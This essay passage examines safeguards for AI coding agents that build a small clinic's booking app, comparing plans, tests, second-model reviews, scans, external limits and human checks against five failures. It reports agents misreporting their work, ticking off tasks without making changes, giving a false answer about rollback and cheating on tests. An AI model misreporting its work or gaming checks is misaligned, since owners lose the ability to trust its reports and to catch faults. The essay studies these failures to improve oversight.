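Sometimes the agent builds exactly what the owner requested but leaves out something the app needs because nobody asked for it. Suppose she asks for a waiting list and the agent creates a table for it without an access rule. Supabase blocks access to new tables by default, so strangers can't get in until someone grants access. That default can't correct the fee or the false report about reminders.

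It is hard to tell a lie from a mistake by looking at the result. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the model "believes" to be false, and acknowledges that honesty has no working definition when researchers can't tell what a model believes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed a job with a nearly completed task list and ticked off the remaining steps without changing any code. It then declared the job done, which matched its list but was false. The owner doesn't have to decide whether such an agent lied, because a record of its actions exposes the false claim.

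Most misreports seem to exaggerate real work instead of inventing it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents, and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. The paper also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 4% misstated which actions the agent had taken. One agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", although the health check had covered an older version.

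The 339 claims may not be typical, because a user had to notice each problem. Still, they suggest that a command log is a limited defence against false assurances. It is good at exposing work that never happened, but many false assurances come with real edits and passing tests.

### Six classes of safeguard

The safeguards fall into six classes, according to what the owner still has to trust the generating model to do.

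| Class | Examples | What still depends on the generating model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own word | Plans, summaries, answers in the chat | Everything |
| Artefacts that the model writes and a machine runs | Tests, database access rules, migrations | Whether it wrote the right thing |
| A second model | AI code review, AI penetration tests | Less, though the second model may share its mistakes |
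| Fixed checks that the platform runs | Rule-based scans, lists of changed files | Every fault that the check doesn't cover |
| Limits enforced outside the model | Withheld database credentials, secret storage, a shared login | Everything that the limit allows |
| Human judgement from outside | The owner's test cases, a hired reviewer | Whatever the person doesn't examine |

Some safeguards depend only partly on the model being honest. In Claude Code's plan mode, software outside the model blocks edits, but the owner has to trust the model to describe its plan honestly. When a second model runs a penetration test, the owner or a helper can repeat any attack that worked, so the owner has to trust that model only if it finds nothing.

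A publish gate is a limit, but it can block only what a scan finds, and the owner can often dismiss the finding. A backup is a limit only if the agent can't find a key that lets it delete the backup. Replit's block on changing production data limits the agent's own commands, but not the code that the agent writes and the owner publishes.

Involving a person doesn't always add human judgement. When the owner approves a command she can't understand, she is in effect relying on the model to be honest, and a freelancer who forwards an AI review is selling her a second model's judgement. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) points out that code tests may not suit a user's expertise, and suggests that agents present their work in a form the user can judge, such as a rendered web page. When the owner checks a £20 fee on her screen, her judgement is independent of the model because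 she knows what the fee should be.

### When one safeguard belongs to two classes

The database enforces row-level security (RLS) rules exactly, but the model that generates the software usually writes them. The model's honesty matters little here because a reviewer can read the rules straight from the database, but the model still has to write them correctly and not change them afterwards. The owner's direct requests add her own judgement. After a review, she could also remove the agent's permission to change access rules, but then a person would have to write the rules for every new table.

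*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a much stricter version of this arrangement. An agent writes security software, and a program called a prover checks mathematically that the code meets its specification for every possible input. The method treats the agent as unreliable and does not rely on its judgment of whether the code is correct. However, the proof does not show that the specification itself is right. A prover could confirm that the clinic's database follows the rule `using (true)`, even though that rule lets any stranger read every booking.

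A test also depends partly on the model, because a machine runs it but the model supplies the expected result unless the owner does. A second agent can instead write the tests from the same instructions without seeing the code, as in the system that *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes. This makes the second agent less likely to adopt the first one's assumptions, but the paper doesn't describe the two as formally independent. If the instructions are incomplete, both agents may miss the same requirement, so an owner who never mentions the 24-hour limit can't expect either agent to test for it.

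A scanner provides evidence of a fault independently of the model that wrote the code, but that model usually makes the repair. Jha and colleagues cite research showing that when models repair infrastructure settings flagged by a scanner, they can introduce ways to gain extra permissions that the scanner's rules don't cover, so a second scan could find nothing wrong. The owner should treat a clean second scan as evidence about the original fault, but still treat the repair as new, unchecked code.

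A second model can also check the agent's report against the platform's records. Yang and colleagues built a detector that does this using GPT-6 Astra. It caught 87% of the claims they had judged unfaithful, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The same model caught 60% when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector may do worse elsewhere, because the researchers designed it around their own categories and scored it against their own judgements. It also checks only the report, so it would pass an accurate description of the wrong cancellation fee.

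### Five failures and what stops them

The table below covers five ways the agent can fail. It can leave the appointments table without RLS, start the cancellation fee at the wrong hour, wipe the live bookings, claim to have built reminder emails when it hasn't, or put the secret payment key in the browser code.

| Safeguard | Records open to strangers | Wrong fee logic | Deleted data | False claim of completion | Leaked key |
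|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and summaries | May detect: she may notice that no step limits access | May detect: the plan may state the wrong hour | May detect: the summary may mention it | Does nothing: the summary is the false claim | May detect: the summary may mention where the key is |
| Tests the agent writes | May detect: if one requests bookings without a login | May detect: if the expected fee is right | Does nothing: the tests don't count real bookings | May detect: a test of the missing emails would fail | Does nothing: payments work either way |
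| A second model | May detect: it can read the access rules | May detect: if it knows the clinic's rule | May detect: a model that vets commands may block it | May detect: it can compare the report with the code | May detect: it can read the browser code |
| Rule-based scans | Detects: the setting is in the database | Does nothing: no rule covers the clinic's fees | Does nothing: it looks for known faults, not missing bookings | Does nothing: it doesn't read the agent's reports | May detect: if it covers keys, which Lovable's Quick scan doesn't |
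| Limits outside the model | Prevents: but only until the agent grants access | Does nothing: the wrong fee breaks no limit | Prevents: the agent has no credentials to change live data | Does nothing: they restrict actions, not reports | Prevents: if only the server ever receives the key |
| The owner's own tests | Detects: a direct request without a login returns bookings | Detects: the 23-hour case gives the wrong fee | Detects: the calendar is empty | Detects: no reminder arrives | Does nothing: the app looks the same to her |
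| A hired reviewer | May detect: skill varies | May detect: if she supplies her fee cases | Does nothing: the review covers one version, usually on a copy | May detect: the code for the emails is missing | May detect: a search of the browser code would find it |

Backups aren't in the table because they neither prevent nor reveal a deletion, though they can make it reversible.

The owner's tests do surprisingly well, partly because the table includes failures with visible effects and she knows what to look for. The leaked key is an exception. A technical limit can't catch a wrong fee, because the app is allowed to charge fees and only the clinic knows the right amount. For deleted data, detection comes too late to save the original records, so the limit on the agent's credentials matters most.

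### Independence in safety engineering

Safety engineers have long ranked checks by who does them. NASA's *SWE-141*, a software requirement for the agency's most important projects, calls for verification by an organisation that is independent in three ways. Technical independence means its staff didn't help develop the software. Managerial independence means it has a separate chain of command and decides for itself what to examine. Financial independence means the developers don't control its budget. NASA's reasons include unintentional bias as well as conflicts of interest, so even honest developers need an independent check.

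IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, links how independent a safety assessor should be to the harm a failure could cause. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) adapts the standard's 1998 edition for mining equipment. If a failure could cause a minor injury, one independent person can do the assessment. If it could threaten someone's life, the paper advises against relying on one independent person and strongly recommends a separate department or a third party. A novel design or a lack of service history can also justify more independence, and both apply to a new app written by AI. The standard's 2010 edition, quoted in Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, still sets minimum levels of independence.

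The six classes are not a simple ranking, because a safeguard can have one of NASA's three kinds of independence and lack another. Lovable's Quick scan is technically independent of the generating model, but Lovable provides both the scan and the coding agent. That probably doesn't affect the result of any one check, but it may affect which checks Lovable runs and whether a critical finding blocks publishing by default. A hired reviewer who hopes to win the repair work also lacks financial independence.

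*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a framework for evaluating AI systems that rates separately how independent the producer of the evidence is and how well a control has been shown to work. The control scale starts with a control that merely exists, then rises through a review of its design and a measurement of its effectiveness to independent verification of that measurement. The framework is one researcher's proposal and nobody has validated it, but the distinction exposes another weakness in the six classes. A limit can be entirely outside the model's control without any evidence that it works, so the owner may have better reason to trust a careful test of her own than a limit that nobody has tried to get around.

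Newer schemes for AI use similar ladders. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) starts with an institution's own documents, then moves to its own tests and finally to tests by an independent assessor. But these ladders assume that separate organisations will make different mistakes, and AI undermines that assumption. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that two organisations can meet all three of NASA's conditions and still share blind spots because they use the same model. It recommends measuring how independent each pair is, as the correlation term does in the formula for two AI reviewers. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adds that the older standards didn't anticipate a producer that optimises against its own evaluator, as coding agents do when they cheat on tests.

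*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) uses programs written by agents to revisit 1986 work by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. The 48 agent-written programs had 429 coincident failures, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the faults came from a few weaknesses in the specification. Combining the programs by majority vote still reduced failures considerably.

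If the owner's instructions are incomplete, improving them may help more than paying for another AI review. For example, if no one has specified who may read the visit notes, several agents could all leave them open without misreporting anything.

### Whether honesty is the right measure

Most of the documented harm didn't require a dishonest model. The readable databases that Wiz, UpGuard and others found came mainly from unsafe defaults and from missing or badly written rules. Jha and colleagues describe insecure code generation as mostly accidental. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) tested older agents and found exploitable vulnerabilities in more than 70% of the code that worked correctly.

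A perfectly honest agent would prevent only one of the five failures in the table, the false claim of completion. It could still leave the appointments open, misread the fee, wipe the bookings and expose the key. It would report any of these mistakes it noticed, but it might not notice them.

The owner depends on the agent's reports for almost everything she can't test. She asks it which settings contain keys, which logins it used for a direct request and which functions can mark a booking as paid. If one of these answers is false, even a good safeguard can fail. For example, the direct request proves nothing about patients' access if the agent secretly used the same patient's login for all three requests. In a real case, Replit's agent gave Jason Lemkin a false answer about rollback.

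False reports also discourage people from checking. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, users had already noticed something wrong and still needed an average of 4.3 more turns to deal with an unfaithful claim. An honest report can also help with other failures. If the agent wrote "I haven't checked whether patients can read each other's bookings", the owner would know what to test next.

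Asking whether a safeguard depends on the model's honesty is therefore useful when the safeguard relies on the model's own word, but too narrow for the other classes. For those, it is more useful to ask how much the safeguard depends on the model being right. The owner also can't realistically buy protection against a model that sets out to deceive her. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of audit for AI companies, and the highest, which aims to detect active deception, requires continuous verification and a full understanding of the company's systems and hardware. It is much easier for the clinic to withhold the credentials that would let an agent delete its bookings, and this protects the bookings whether the agent is dishonest or just confused.

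### Whether better models shrink the problem

More capable models should make fewer mistakes, and there is some evidence that agents are improving. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions for misalignment, such as an agent misreading a request or breaking an instruction. The rate of misalignment per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the remaining cases, but they could still have become rarer if other failures fell faster.

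Older research suggests that more capable models aren't necessarily more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest when pressured to lie. More encouragingly, GPT-6 Astra misreported its coding work less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's more recent tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the most advanced models hallucinate less, but that researchers have documented cases of strategic dishonesty.

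A better model may also think of protections the owner never mentioned and ask her who should see the visit notes, but she would still make the decision.

The mistakes that a better agent still makes may be harder to notice. Suppose today's agent makes 20 mistakes in the clinic's app and the owner notices 15. A better agent makes only 8, but she notices just 3 because most of the obvious ones are gone. Either way, the app contains five mistakes that she doesn't know about. These numbers are invented, and a better agent might well leave fewer hidden mistakes too. But an owner who finds 3 problems instead of 15 will probably trust the app more and test it less. She should therefore repeat her tests for access and payments after a model upgrade, even if the new agent seems to make almost no mistakes.
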